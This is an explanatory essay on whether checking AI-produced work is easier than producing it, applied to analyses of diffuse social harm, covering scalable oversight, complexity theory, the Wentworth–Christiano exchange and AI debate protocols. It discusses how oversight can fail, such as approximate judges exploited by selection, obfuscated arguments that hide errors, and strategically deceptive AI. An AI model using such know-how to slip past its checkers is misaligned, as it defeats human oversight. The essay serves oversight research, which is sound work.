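# Is checking easier than producing for analyses of diffuse social harm?

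## What is being compared when people ask whether checking is easier than producing?

A sudoku is a nine-by-nine grid that the solver fills with the digits 1 to 9 so that no row, column or three-by-three box contains a digit twice. A hard one can take an hour to solve. Checking a completed grid takes a minute or two, because the checker only has to compare it with the printed clues and look for repeated digits, without knowing how the solver found the answer. The solver's job is producing, which means arriving at an answer or analysis in the first place. The checker's job is checking, which means deciding whether someone else's answer or analysis is right. Computer scientists call these generation and verification. The generation-verification gap is the amount by which checking is easier or more reliable than producing. It is large for a sudoku but can be zero or negative for other tasks.

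Many plans for keeping advanced AI under human control rely on checking work being much easier than producing it. If people can judge work that they could not have done, they can supervise AI systems more able than themselves. This reasoning fits puzzles and formal proofs well. It is much less clear whether it fits analyses of diffuse social harm, which is harm made of small effects on very many people, with no single identifiable victim or event. A slight rise in loneliness across a country would be an example. Unlike the correctness of a sudoku solution, the size of such a harm depends on what would otherwise have happened, on how the analysts framed the question, and on how they weigh one person's loss against another's gain.

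### Why AI oversight leans on the claim

Leike, Krueger and colleagues gave an early formal statement of the idea that checking is easier than producing in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018). They proposed that people score what an AI system does, that a second model learn to predict the scores, and that the system be trained to maximise the predicted scores. They explicitly assumed that, for many tasks, "evaluation of outcomes is easier than producing the correct behavior". "Easier" could mean less labour, less effort or fewer insights. If the assumption holds, users can train an AI system to do things they cannot do themselves, then use it to help evaluate the next one.

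Jan Leike, who has worked on AI alignment (getting AI systems to act as people intend) at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, defended the assumption that checking is easier than producing in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). He draws on examples from several domains. Most computer scientists believe that many formal problems have solutions that are easier to check than to find. Spectators can tell who is winning a football match they could never have played in, and shoppers can compare smartphones they could not build. Employers spend far less time judging an employee's work than the employee spends doing it, and if those judgements carried no information, firms that skipped them would outcompete the rest. Leike concludes that checking is probably easier in alignment research too, but other researchers dispute this generalisation. OpenAI adopted his conclusion as policy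 in *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), which Leike co-wrote. The company expected human researchers to spend more and more of their effort reviewing research by AI systems and less producing their own.

The plan allows people to check with help from AI. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike (2023) described a large code base with subtle bugs. A person may never find a bug alone, but if a second AI system points to the line and supplies an input that makes it fail, the person can confirm the fault quickly. Debate, a protocol in which two AI systems argue over an answer in front of a weaker judge, is based on the same hope that AI help can make checking easier.

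In nearly all of Leike's examples where checking is easier than producing, the outcome is easy to observe: a match has a scoreboard, and a shopper can hold the phone. Nutritional supplements, which the essay also discusses, are harder to judge. Buyers can take them and see how they feel, but finding out what the capsules contain takes laboratory equipment, and low-quality products flood the market. The essay also concedes that checking is sometimes harder than producing. Writing a signature is easier than telling whether one is genuine, and someone who must review possibly malicious code without running it might do better to rewrite it from scratch.

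Leike made two further concessions that are more relevant to diffuse social harm, since analyses of it involve a good deal of economic policy and some philosophy. When asked in the 2023 talk about institutions in the wider world, he doubted that anyone has a good system for working out which economic policies are good. *All of janleike's Comments + Replies*, a collection of forum posts, includes the remark that evaluation in philosophy is often much harder, and perhaps not always easier than generation.

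### What makes a task easy to check

Checking an answer can take much less work than producing it, even though one might expect the checker to have to retrace the producer's steps. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024), a post on the mathematician John D. Cook's website, gives factoring as a counterexample to that expectation. Recovering two 1,000-digit primes from their product is practically impossible, but confirming them takes a split second because the checker only has to multiply them. The two primes are a certificate, a short piece of evidence that lets a checker confirm an answer quickly without retracing how it was found. A filled-in sudoku grid is another example of a certificate.

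The AI researcher Jason Wei drew up a broader list in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025). Wei was asking which tasks AI systems can readily learn by trial and error, and named five properties:

- everyone agrees on what a good solution is;
- a check takes a few seconds;
- many solutions can go through the check at once;
- the result of the check tracks the real quality of the solution closely;
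- the check can rank solutions by degree, as well as pass or fail them.

Wei also lists tasks without the asymmetry. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes as much work as adding them. Following someone else's data-processing code can take as long as writing it, which matters here because most social-science results come from such code. Some tasks take longer to check than to produce. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. Proposing a diet of bison and broccoli takes a second, but showing that it benefits a general population would take years.

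The diet example compares a bare hypothesis with a full test of it, so it is an imperfect precedent for social harm. A finished analysis also contains data and estimates, which a checker may be able to use. The fair comparison is therefore between the effort of producing the whole analysis and the effort of deciding whether to believe it.

### Cheaper, cheap and reliable

People who say that checking is easier may mean that it takes less work than producing, that it takes little work, or that it is reliable. Any of these claims can be true without the others. A computer can check a 900-digit sum almost instantly and without error, but the check takes no less work than the addition. If a study took 10,000 hours and a thorough check took 2,000, the check would be a fifth of the work, but hardly any newspaper or regulator could spare the time.

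When people say that checking is easier than producing, the claim they most often leave unproved is that checking is reliable. Leike's evidence from academic research is an example. A paper for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, takes more than 1,000 hours to write, and its four reviews take about 12 hours in total. When an experiment sent the same papers to separate committees, the committees agreed on acceptance or rejection 77 per cent of the time. These figures are good evidence that reviewing takes much less time than writing and that reviewers respond to something real. It is less clear how reliable the reviews are, because two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree 62.5 per cent of the time. Agreement also cannot show that the reviewers are responding to correctness, and Leike claims only that checking is easier than producing when the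 task is to write a paper that gets accepted.

A check can also be reliable on honest work but fail on work that someone selected to pass it. In *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) set three conditions for a checker: its approvals must track the truth, checking must take far less effort than producing, and a producer trained against it must not be able to get false claims approved. In a small experiment, they had computers search for hidden four-step arithmetic programs. One judge ran each candidate program, while the other predicted its quality from surface features. A candidate picked at random scored about 0.08 out of 1. When the judge that ran the programs chose the best of 2,048 candidates, its choice scored 0.83. The surface judge's choices improved up to about 512 candidates and then got worse, falling to 0.10 at 2,048, because a larger pool holds more bad programs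 that happen to look good. The size of this effect varies: in a richer version of the task, the surface judge's performance levelled off instead of collapsing. They argue that checkers meeting all three conditions exist today only where there is a formal ground truth, as in proofs, running code and the rules of games. Elsewhere, checkers judge approximately. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) makes the point that such judgement raises the expected quality of what gets through without guaranteeing that any of it is correct.

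Checking can even be less reliable than producing. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained language models on invented facts and found that the models could usually confirm a fact before they could state it, which is the usual pattern. They then changed the facts and trained the models on the new versions. The models gave the new answers when asked to produce them, but when asked to check answers, they confirmed both the new ones and the old ones.

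### An invented example

In an invented example, a research team concludes that an AI companion app, a chat program that people talk to as they would to a friend, did net harm. One million isolated users gained 0.03 well-being points each, a total gain of 30,000. Nine million other users, who spent a little less time with people, lost 0.004 points each, a total loss of 36,000. The net effect is a loss of 6,000 points.

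The average falls by 0.004 points if one person in 250 drops by a full point and nobody else changes. No user would notice the change in the average or be able to testify to it. It exists only as a difference between two large groups, and the verdict on the app depends on it.

The result depends on the team's estimate of the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the suspected cause. Nobody observed the nine million users living without the app, so the team had to infer what their well-being would have been from other people who resemble them. If the team used a different comparison group and estimated a loss of 0.003 per user, the losses would total 27,000 and the app would have done a net good of 3,000. The app does net harm only if the loss per user is above about 0.0033.

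The net effect changes again with the framing, which is the choice of question, population, outcome, baseline and period that analysts make before they estimate anything. The team asked about users, but users have friends who may now see less of them. If four million friends lost 0.002 points each, the net would fall by another 8,000 points to −14,000. The original report made no mistake by leaving friends out, because its question was only about users.

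The total also depends on the weights, which are the importance given to each person's or each kind of gain or loss. The team counted every point equally. Someone who thinks help for isolated people matters twice as much would count those people's gains as 60,000 and get a total of +24,000. Any weight above 1.2 on those gains turns net harm into net benefit.

| Choice | Gains | Losses | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
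| The team's report | 30,000 | 36,000 | −6,000 |
| Counterfactual: other users lose 0.003 | 30,000 | 27,000 | +3,000 |
| Framing: add four million friends | 30,000 | 44,000 | −14,000 |
| Weights: isolated users' gains count double | 60,000 | 36,000 | +24,000 |

The choices also combine. Using the smaller loss and including the friends gives a net of −5,000, which is close to the original figure but for quite different reasons. A specification is a complete set of analytical choices that turns a dataset into an estimate, and a real study involves many more choices than these.

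If the team had published only the words "net harm", a checker would have had no reasoning to examine. Leike, Krueger and colleagues acknowledged in 2018 that their assumption fails for yes-or-no questions, where judging the answer means working it out. They expected it to hold again once the user asks for an explanation, since explanations are typically easier to evaluate than to produce. The report on the app is such an explanation, but whether it is easier to check than to produce depends on whether it is a typical case. The same paper left out of scope how to trade off different people's preferences. In the app example, that trade-off is the choice of weights, which moves the total by 30,000 points.

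In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) call work of this sort fuzzy. Fuzzy tasks lack clear criteria, while crisp tasks are those where experts reliably agree on what is correct. They single out the fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed. They write about evidence for the safety of AI systems, but one of their warnings also applies here. Findings can each be correct within their stated uncertainty and still add up to a wrong conclusion if they share an assumption and whoever combines them treats them as independent. Five studies of the app that all used the same unsuitable comparison group, for example, would agree and all be wrong. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Leike reported that his team had made little progress on supervising AI on hard fuzzy tasks, despite devoting much of its 2025 oversight research to them.

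### Four levels of checking

How hard the report is to check depends on how thorough the check is. The least thorough check is *reading*, which means judging the report as it stands. Reading takes an afternoon and is enough to confirm that nine million times 0.004 is 36,000, to try another weight if the report gives the subtotals, and perhaps to notice that the friends are missing. *Re-running* means running the team's code on the team's data. This will show whether the team mistyped a result or left out a step. But if the team used a bad comparison group, re-running will still return the published 0.004.

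A checker who suspects the comparison group has to try *re-analysing*, which means taking the same data and making other choices. Re-analysing might produce the 0.003 figure. It requires much of the skill that the original work did, and some way to decide which of the two figures to believe. *Rebuilding* starts again from the question, with a new design and usually new data. If the first team never surveyed the friends, only a rebuilt study could measure what happened to them. Rebuilding takes about as much work as producing the original analysis.

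Reading takes far less effort than the other three levels of checking, and it is what people usually mean when they say that checking is easy. In the app example, reading catches arithmetic errors, but finding the choice that reverses the verdict requires checking two levels deeper.

### Slow effects of AI on society

Some of the harms that worry AI researchers most are diffuse in this way. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a future in which AI replaces people bit by bit in the economy, culture and government, with no single moment of takeover, until human influence over all three is permanently lost. They argue that people might fail to stop this because pressure in one area spreads to the others. For example, companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the proceeds on shaping policy and public opinion. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead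 Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) adds that the losses of control may be too subtle to detect before humans have lost authority. Anyone deciding whether to slow such a process would need an assessment of it, quite possibly one written by an AI system, and would have to judge whether that assessment was right.

Early attempts to measure the process include *Tracking AI Influence*, a public website that collects indicators of AI's growing role in economic, cultural and social life. Counting how much people use AI is easier than telling whether they have lost control. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* argues that if everyone uses AI to write all their code, they may have lost control of something or may simply be getting more done, and the adoption figure is the same either way. The post suggests adding interviews, self-reports, and tests that give human overseers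 decisions they ought to reject, to see whether they approve them. Current AI evaluations do not help much because, according to RAND's *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, they cover capabilities, safety and alignment but not structural effects on human decision-making.

The choices that changed the app's total, the counterfactual and the weights, also appear in this literature. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) defines a person's disempowerment as what they could have attained without the AI adviser, minus what they can expect to attain with it, both judged by the preferences they started with. This formula is precise, but its first term is a counterfactual. Weights appear in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), which puts human influence on a scale from 0 to 1 but warns that the scale has no calibration and that any reading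 depends on value judgements about which forms of influence matter and whose interests count.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), the largest empirical study so far, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude, looking for exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Severe potential for distorted beliefs, the most common severe form, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. For privacy reasons, the study examined single conversations, and it mostly measured the potential for harm because the researchers could rarely see what users did next. Data of this kind would not show a loss of influence across a whole society. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, moderate or severe cases seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but a change in who submits ratings could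 produce the same trend. Users also rated the flagged conversations more favourably than average. They may genuinely want to defer to the assistant, or they may be poorly placed to notice the harm.

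## What do the theorems about proofs and puzzles guarantee?

The idea that checking is easier than producing has its most exact form in complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much work problems take. One standard example is the subset-sum problem. Do some of the numbers 11, 17, 24, 38, 45 and 59 add up to exactly 86? A person with no better method can try all 63 selections of one or more numbers. A person who receives the selection 17, 24 and 45, which is called a certificate, needs only two additions and a comparison to confirm that the answer is yes.

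The difference widens quickly as the list grows. Sixty numbers allow more than a billion billion selections, and a computer trying a billion per second would need about 36 years to try them all. Checking a certificate takes at most 59 additions. One faster search method splits the list into halves, computes every sum within each half and looks for a matching pair, which cuts the 36 years to minutes. But its work still doubles with every two extra numbers, while the check grows by at most two additions.

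Computer scientists count a method as fast if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, such as the square or the cube. P is the class of yes-or-no questions that a fast method can answer. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short certificate that a fast method can confirm, and no certificate passes that check when the answer is "no". Subset sum belongs to NP. So does every question in P, because the checker can ignore the certificate and answer the question directly. Whether NP also contains questions outside P is a famous open problem.

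If P equalled NP, whatever is fast to check would also be fast to find, at least on this coarse scale. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ, but the question was still open in late November 2026, according to Basu and Sabin's *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (2026). AI systems had just proved a closely related statement in algebra, and the theorist Scott Aaronson wrote that he now felt a proof of P ≠ NP was "not far".

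Even that proof would guarantee less than people tend to infer from it. It would show that no fast method solves every instance of certain problems, but not how hard any particular instance is. The classes also describe how work grows with the size of the input, which may matter little at the sizes people encounter. In October 2026 OpenAI refuted the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), the conjecture that a standard problem in NP needs a number of steps that grows exponentially with its size. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the new method is an exhaustive search unless the input has at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses, which no computer could store.

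*Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026) points out that people also use P versus NP more loosely, for the general notion that whatever we can check efficiently we can also compute efficiently. A recent result in number theory illustrates the gap between checking and producing in this looser sense. An unreleased OpenAI model proved in eight pages that Landau–Siegel zeros, which mathematicians had spent decades trying to rule out, do not exist. Mathematicians then shortened the proof to five pages, which an expert can check in a few hours, according to 新智元's *OpenAI破译数论百年悬案，揭开P≠NP重大线索！千禧年神题逼近了* (2026). Joshua Batson, a researcher at Anthropic, joked that many unsolved problems had turned out to be obvious relative to AI, and the size of the gap does depend on who is searching.

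These results don't cover problems in general, because NP contains, by definition, only questions whose yes-answers are easy to check. Anyone who wants to apply the results to an analysis of social harm must first show that the analysis resembles those questions.

### Proving that nothing was left out

Suppose the question is whether any of the six numbers add up to 85. The answer is no, so there is no selection to display, and a sceptic may have to check all 63. Some "no" answers do have short proofs. If every number on the list were even, one line would show that no selection can reach an odd total. coNP is the class of questions whose "no" answers always have short proofs. Most computer scientists expect that NP and coNP differ, in which case no proof method gives short proofs for every "no" answer to subset sum.

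Claims about harm have a similar asymmetry. A critic who thinks that the report on the companion app overlooked the users' friends can name the group, and any reader can confirm within minutes that the report left it out. If the team replies that it left out nobody important, that claim must also hold for parents, colleagues, and groups that no one has thought of. The critic's task is somewhat harder than this comparison suggests, because naming the friends does not prove that they lost 0.002 points each. The team may also have a counterpart to the even-number trick. The report's net figure was −6,000, so the team could defend the verdict without listing the omitted groups if it could show that together they gained less than 6,000 points.

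A net harm is also a total, and certificates are poorly suited to proving totals. Among the six numbers, 17, 24 and 59 add up to 100, and so do 17, 38 and 45. Displaying both selections proves that there are at least two, but proving that there are exactly two also requires ruling out a third.

### Questioning a stronger party

A checker who can ask questions can do much more than one who can only read a written certificate. In an interactive proof, a verifier with limited time questions a prover with unlimited computing power, choosing some of the questions at random. An honest prover must convince the verifier of a true claim with high probability, and any prover, even a dishonest one, must have at most a small chance of convincing the verifier of a false claim.

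A well-known protocol concerns graphs, which are sets of dots joined by lines. Two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the dots of one turns it into the other. A ring of six dots and a pair of separate triangles each have six dots and six lines, with two lines at every dot, but no relabelling turns one into the other. Proving that two graphs are isomorphic is easy for anyone who has the relabelling, which serves as a certificate. Proving that they are not seems to require ruling out every relabelling, of which there are 720 for six dots and more than 10^157 for a hundred.

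The verifier can avoid that search. It secretly flips a coin to pick one of the two graphs, relabels the dots at random, and shows the prover only the result. The prover has to name the original. If the graphs differ, a powerful enough prover always can, because relabeling the dots doesn't change how they are connected. If they are the same graph under different labels, the relabeled copy is equally likely to have come from either one, so the prover can only guess. A prover making a false claim would pass 20 rounds about once in a million attempts. The verifier only has to relabel a graph 20 times and compare each answer with its coin flip.

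The protocol works because the verifier has both graphs and can choose between them. Someone checking the report on the app can observe only one of the two worlds the report compares, the one in which people used the app.

In 1990 the cryptographer Adi Shamir, building on work by Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan, proved that interactive proofs exist for exactly the problems in PSPACE, a result known as IP = PSPACE. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory limited to a fixed power of the input's length, however long the computation takes. It contains NP, coNP and the problem of counting solutions, so a verifier with little time can check totals that it could not compute itself.

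A small case shows how. Suppose the formula 3x + 2y + xy gives a value for each combination of two yes-or-no traits, where x and y are each 0 or 1. The four values are 0, 3, 2 and 6, and the prover claims that they total 11. Anyone can add four numbers, but thirty traits would produce more than a billion. The verifier therefore proceeds in rounds:

1. It asks the prover to sum over y alone and send what remains as a formula in x. The honest reply is 7x + 2. At x = 0 and x = 1 this gives 2 and 9, which add up to 11 as claimed.
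2. It picks a random number for x from a large range, say 5. The reply gives 37 there. The verifier asks for the formula in y when x is 5, and the honest answer is 7y + 15. At 0 and 1 this gives 15 and 22, which add up to 37.
3. It picks a random number for y, say 4, where the answer gives 43. It then puts x = 5 and y = 4 into the original formula itself and gets 15 + 8 + 20, which is also 43.

A prover who claimed a total of 12 would have to send a false formula in the first round, such as 8x + 2. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so the false formula almost always gives a wrong value at a random number. At x = 5 it gives 42 instead of 37, and the prover then has to defend 42. The verifier's own calculation at the end almost always exposes the falsehood. With thirty traits, there would be thirty rounds and one such calculation.

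This could help a checker of diffuse harm by replacing a sum over millions with a short conversation, but the guarantee holds only if the verifier has the correct formula for the last step. The dispute over the app is about that formula, because the two comparison groups imply different losses per user. Given either side's formula, the protocol would confirm that side's total. Debate between AI systems builds on interactive proofs and replaces the last calculation with human judgement.

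### Wentworth's halting program and Christiano's reply

In a short 2022 post, *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth objected to drawing conclusions about everyday checking from complexity theory. His example is writing a program that halts, or eventually stops. Writing one is trivial, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can decide whether an arbitrary program halts. Wentworth concludes that checking is easier than producing among problems where checking is easy, which is a much less impressive claim than the usual one.

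Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that studies how to keep AI systems honest and safe, answered with an analogy about a pile of sand. Making a pile more than six inches tall is easy, and so is recognising one, unless it is barely over six inches, in which case the customer can ask for a taller pile. Likewise, a customer who asks for a program that halts and receives one they can't understand can say "try again".

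Other commenters said the problem was that Wentworth's producer supplied a program without a proof that it halts, which is like supplying the product of two large primes without the primes. Research on software supports this point. In *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*, Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato compared finding true statements about a program's behaviour with checking statements already supplied, and formalized the popular belief that finding them is harder. Impossibility results like Turing's concern methods that must work for all programs, so they don't rule out checking in particular cases. The newsletter Computer Things notes that the task can be feasible for specific kinds of program and input.

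Wentworth replied that the danger comes from adversaries and from claims that must hold for every input. He argued that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every problem, and that writing secure software is easier than verifying that software is secure. Christiano accepted the last point but thought it mattered little. In his view, delegation to AI needs only a meaningful chance of catching fraud, and a second AI system can point out flaws for people to confirm, as in Leike's example of the buggy code base. Christiano had looked at entries to a contest in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and found that laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly when shown the relevant lines. He asked for a case where they could not.

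Wentworth doubted that the absence of such cases proved much, because people would tend not to notice them. He cited the unreliability of juries as indirect evidence that ordinary people often cannot tell which lawyer has found a real flaw. Another commenter disputed that inference because jurors may misunderstand their instructions or ignore them. Christiano's answer was to look at cases where the truth eventually comes out, such as computer security, where someone who claims to have found a hole can prove it by breaking in. That is a reasonable test for software, but it doesn't resolve a further commenter's concern that repairing each fault an AI system reports gives no assurance that none remain. A reported fault is like a certificate for "yes", but people want a certificate for "no", which they don't have.

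Wentworth's example shows that no theorem makes checking easier across the board. Christiano is right, though, that people can refuse work they cannot follow. Refusing helps most when many answers would do. For example, a customer who wants any program that halts can insist on one that obviously does. But a regulator who wants to know whether a particular app did net harm cannot ask for a different app with clearer effects. The regulator can ask for a clearer argument, but the data may not support one, and rejecting every unclear argument would then mean rejecting honest analyses along with bad ones.

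The dispute resumed in 2024, when Wentworth published *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*. He argued that most of the goods in his house are bad in ways he never noticed when buying them, and that delegating AI safety research would fail for the same reason. One critic objected that he had gone from claiming that some properties are hard to check to claiming that most important ones are. Wentworth answered that delegation is blocked if people cannot check even one property that the system must have for them to survive. His candidates included whether an AI system is strategically deceptive and whether it builds another AI.

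The critic replied that strategic deception covers many behaviours, some of which people can detect. Detecting them would give developers evidence about what a training process tends to produce, and they could stop using that process until they understood it better. The critic also conceded that such checks would probably not save developers who were committed to building a powerful system anyway, so the two sides disagreed less than it first appeared. Wentworth's argument is sound where one undetected failure is fatal and nobody will stop on partial evidence, but it is weaker where people can correct their mistakes.

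For the app, the comparison group is the only property that matters. A reader could confirm everything else in the report and still have the verdict backwards. A regulator who made that mistake could usually reverse the decision a few years later, but this would not be possible if an assessment had wrongly cleared a slow and permanent loss of human influence.

### What the theorems take for granted

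In the comments on the 2024 post, Wentworth described shopping for the fridge that was best by his own long-term values. He could not write down any test that would identify it. Even a mathematical proof that a certain fridge was best would not have helped, because he could not have told whether its assumptions about his values were right. Another commenter answered that this should not count as a hard problem in the complexity theorist's sense, because it is not yet a problem in that sense. Extra computing power doesn't help, because nobody can describe a computation that would eventually find the best fridge, as one can for a problem that is merely slow to solve.

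This reply seems right, and it identifies three things the theorems require: a fixed predicate (the exact condition an answer must meet), an agreed input, and a correct final test. In subset sum, the predicate is "adds up to 86", the input is six numbers that both parties can see, and the final test is addition.

Even mathematicians have to make sure they are checking the right predicate. When Anthropic's model Claude proved the algebraic relative of P ≠ NP in November 2026, it supplied 73,000 lines in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. As 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026) explains, Lean cannot check whether the theorem in the code is the one in the paper, with no premise missing and no definition changed. People have to check that by reading the formal statement. Szeider did this for OpenAI's refutation of the exponential time hypothesis and found that the Lean statement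 expressed the intended result correctly, though with a weaker bound. The difficulty is greater for ordinary software. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979) that formal verification was hard to justify because specifying what real programs should do was so complex.

"The app did net harm" becomes a predicate only once someone has settled whose well-being counts, over what period, on what scale and with what weights. A careful report settles all of this, but the resulting predicate reflects the team's choices. A reader who gives double weight to isolated users has a different predicate, so even a flawless check of the team's answer does not answer that reader's question.

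Only part of the input is available. The team can publish its survey file, so everyone can agree on what users reported, but the file cannot contain what the same users would have reported without the app. Wentworth gives two similar examples of missing information. A reader of a single biology paper can look for signs of manipulated data but cannot reliably tell whether the result is correct. If a product depends on a hundred workers doing their parts perfectly and it fails, one worker may be unable to tell, even afterwards, whether their own part was to blame. Likewise, researchers who see a population's well-being fall may be unable to tell whether any one cause was responsible.

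Reading and re-running are good final tests of the report's arithmetic and code. If the team's estimates and equal weights are taken as given, the net figure is as easy to check as a subset sum. No comparable test shows whether the team estimated the loss per user correctly or whether equal weights were right.

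## Can a debate between two AIs make a long social-science argument cheap to judge?

Debate lets a person judge a question that no mechanical test can settle by deciding only a small part of it. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two equally capable AI systems argue before the judge, and training rewards the winner. They split the question into smaller ones, pick one they disagree about, and keep splitting in this way until they reach something the judge can decide directly. The method depends on it being harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie.

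*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an AI system that has written a large change to a program. A second system objects that one function returns a wrong value for a certain input. The first traces the function step by step to defend it, and the second disputes a step that calls an outside library. The first cites the library's documentation, and the second answers that the documentation is for a different version from the one in use. The judge can look up the version number without reading the rest of the change.

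If two AI systems debating each other could point a regulator to the one step on which a 10,000-hour study of social harm depends, the regulator might be able to judge the study in an afternoon.

### How little the judge has to read

In a form of debate called cross-examination, one debater writes out every step of a calculation and the other points to a single error. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) works out how much the judge has to read. It describes the calculation as a circuit, a network of gates that each combine two bits into one. The first debater, Alice, writes down the output of every gate. The second, Bob, names one gate whose output does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads that gate's number, looks up its output and two inputs, and checks that one step.

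Picking out one gate among a million takes about 20 bits, and the three values take 3 more, so the judge reads about 23 bits. The general bound is log₂(circuit size) + 3. A calculation a thousand times longer needs only 10 more bits.

For the report on the companion app, Alice could write down a running total of all nine million users' estimated losses. If Bob says the total goes wrong at user 4,211,907, the judge only has to add that user's estimated loss to the previous total and compare the result with Alice's.

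The bound covers the judge's reading but not the debaters' work. It assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob always finds a faulty gate if there is one. It also assumes every gate has one right output, so cross-examination cannot expose an unsuitable comparison group, and neither can re-running the team's code. *Debate is efficient with your time* leaves open how the amount the judge must read changes when the debaters' computing power is limited, or when some steps require a value judgement from the judge.

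### The judge as an oracle

Theorists include steps that need human judgement by treating the judge as an oracle, a black box that answers questions with yes or no. They then define the right answer to the whole question as whatever follows from the oracle's answers to the smallest questions.

The goal of a debate about the app would therefore be to reach the conclusion the judge would reach after answering every small question in the argument. Even if the debate worked perfectly, its verdict would reflect the judge's mistakes about the comparison group, and judges who used different weights could reach opposite verdicts.

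Researchers who want to rely on debate handle this in different ways. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out how a developer might argue that debate training had made an AI research assistant honest. Its assumptions include good human input, and it limits the assistant to questions about AI research that involve no value judgements. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) instead lists subjective value judgements and trade-offs among the tasks that most need methods like debate, because nobody has an answer key for them. Both positions make sense, since debate has its clearest guarantees where people could agree on the small questions, but people most want help where they do not agree.

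### Errors that neither side can find

In 2020, Beth Barnes described another problem for debaters with limited computing power. In an obfuscated argument, both sides may know there is an error, but neither can find it.

The standard example uses a very large number that is the product of two primes. Alice claims that the number is itself prime. A fast test shows both debaters that she is wrong but does not reveal the factors. Alice splits the range of possible factors into ten intervals and claims that each contains no factor. At least one of those claims is false, but Bob cannot tell which without factoring the number, which is practically impossible. He can only guess, and Alice can split whichever interval he picks into ten more.

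Obfuscated arguments also appeared in early experiments with debate, and they could easily arise in an analysis of social harm. Suppose that an AI system's report on the app makes 400 modelling choices, each of which looks defensible, and reaches a total that no specialist finds believable. A critic may be sure that something is wrong but be unable to identify the choice that caused it.

A 2024 protocol avoids obfuscation by making the debaters write out the complete argument in a form people could judge, but this loses much of the efficiency that made debate attractive. Prover-estimator debate tries to keep that efficiency by changing Bob's role. Alice, the prover, still splits the claim into sub-claims. Bob, the estimator, now gives the probability that each one is true instead of having to find the false one. Alice then picks a sub-claim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or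 too low, and the debate continues on that sub-claim. Alice earns rewards for pointing out real errors in Bob's probabilities.

Suppose that one of ten sub-claims is false and neither side can tell which. Bob gives each a 90 per cent chance of being true. Alice has to guess which one is false, so she will probably pick a true one, for which Bob's estimate is off by only 0.1. If she hides the error again in the next round, his estimate will be off by about 0.01, so Alice gains almost nothing by hiding an error from everyone, including herself.

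However, Bob can also defeat a true argument by giving low probabilities to many of its sub-claims. An honest Alice can be sure of winning only with a stable argument, meaning one in which small errors in the sub-claims don't affect the conclusion too much. The paper measures stability with a number called ρ (rho). If each sub-claim has at most a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ per cent chance of being wrong, and the same ratio applies to other error rates. An argument that needs all 50 of its sub-claims to be true has a ρ of 50, because a 1 per cent chance of error in each can add up to a 50 per cent chance that the conclusion is wrong.

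An earlier version of the paper defined stability with conditional probabilities, which depend on the answers to the other sub-claims. This introduced an error into its main theorem. The July 2026 version instead uses each sub-claim's own chance of being wrong. Under this definition, an argument is stable only if the limit holds even when many sub-claims fail together.

The protocol's guarantee against a dishonest Alice also holds only on average over many questions, so Bob may still lose on a particular one. The proof allows Bob's effort to grow very fast with the number of sub-claims. One factor in the allowed effort is multiplied by eight for each extra sub-claim, so with ten sub-claims it is about a billion.

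### Checking 66 papers or 50

Three of the researchers who worked on the July version, Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, found and fixed the error in the definition. They then designed a simpler protocol with Jonah Brown-Cohen. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) explains the protocol using the example of an AI system that has carried out a quantitative social science project. Such a project involves many choices, each with several plausible options, and some of its rules are unstated, such as the rule against computing hundreds of subgroup results and reporting the most surprising one.

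Suppose Alice has to defend a modelling assumption that everyone would accept if a majority of the 99 published papers on the subject were correct and supported it. Alice says that 66 of them are correct and support it. If there is no such majority, the true number is at most 49, so she is wrong about at least 17 of her 66. Bob does not need to know which ones, because a paper picked at random from the 66 has about a one-in-four chance of being one of them. Ten such checks would catch at least one about 95 per cent of the time.

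If Alice says that 50 of the 99 papers support the assumption but one of those 50 doesn't, there is no majority. If Bob checks one of the 50 at random, he has only a 1 in 50 chance of finding the error, and he can be certain only after checking them all.

The full protocol repeats this idea at several levels:

1. Alice splits her claim into sub-claims and gives an answer to each. Under a rule that everyone accepted beforehand, such as majority vote, her answers must imply her claim.
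2. Bob calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in those answers. If the sensitivity exceeds a fixed limit, Alice loses at once.
3. Otherwise Bob picks one sub-claim at random, and Alice has to defend it in the same way.
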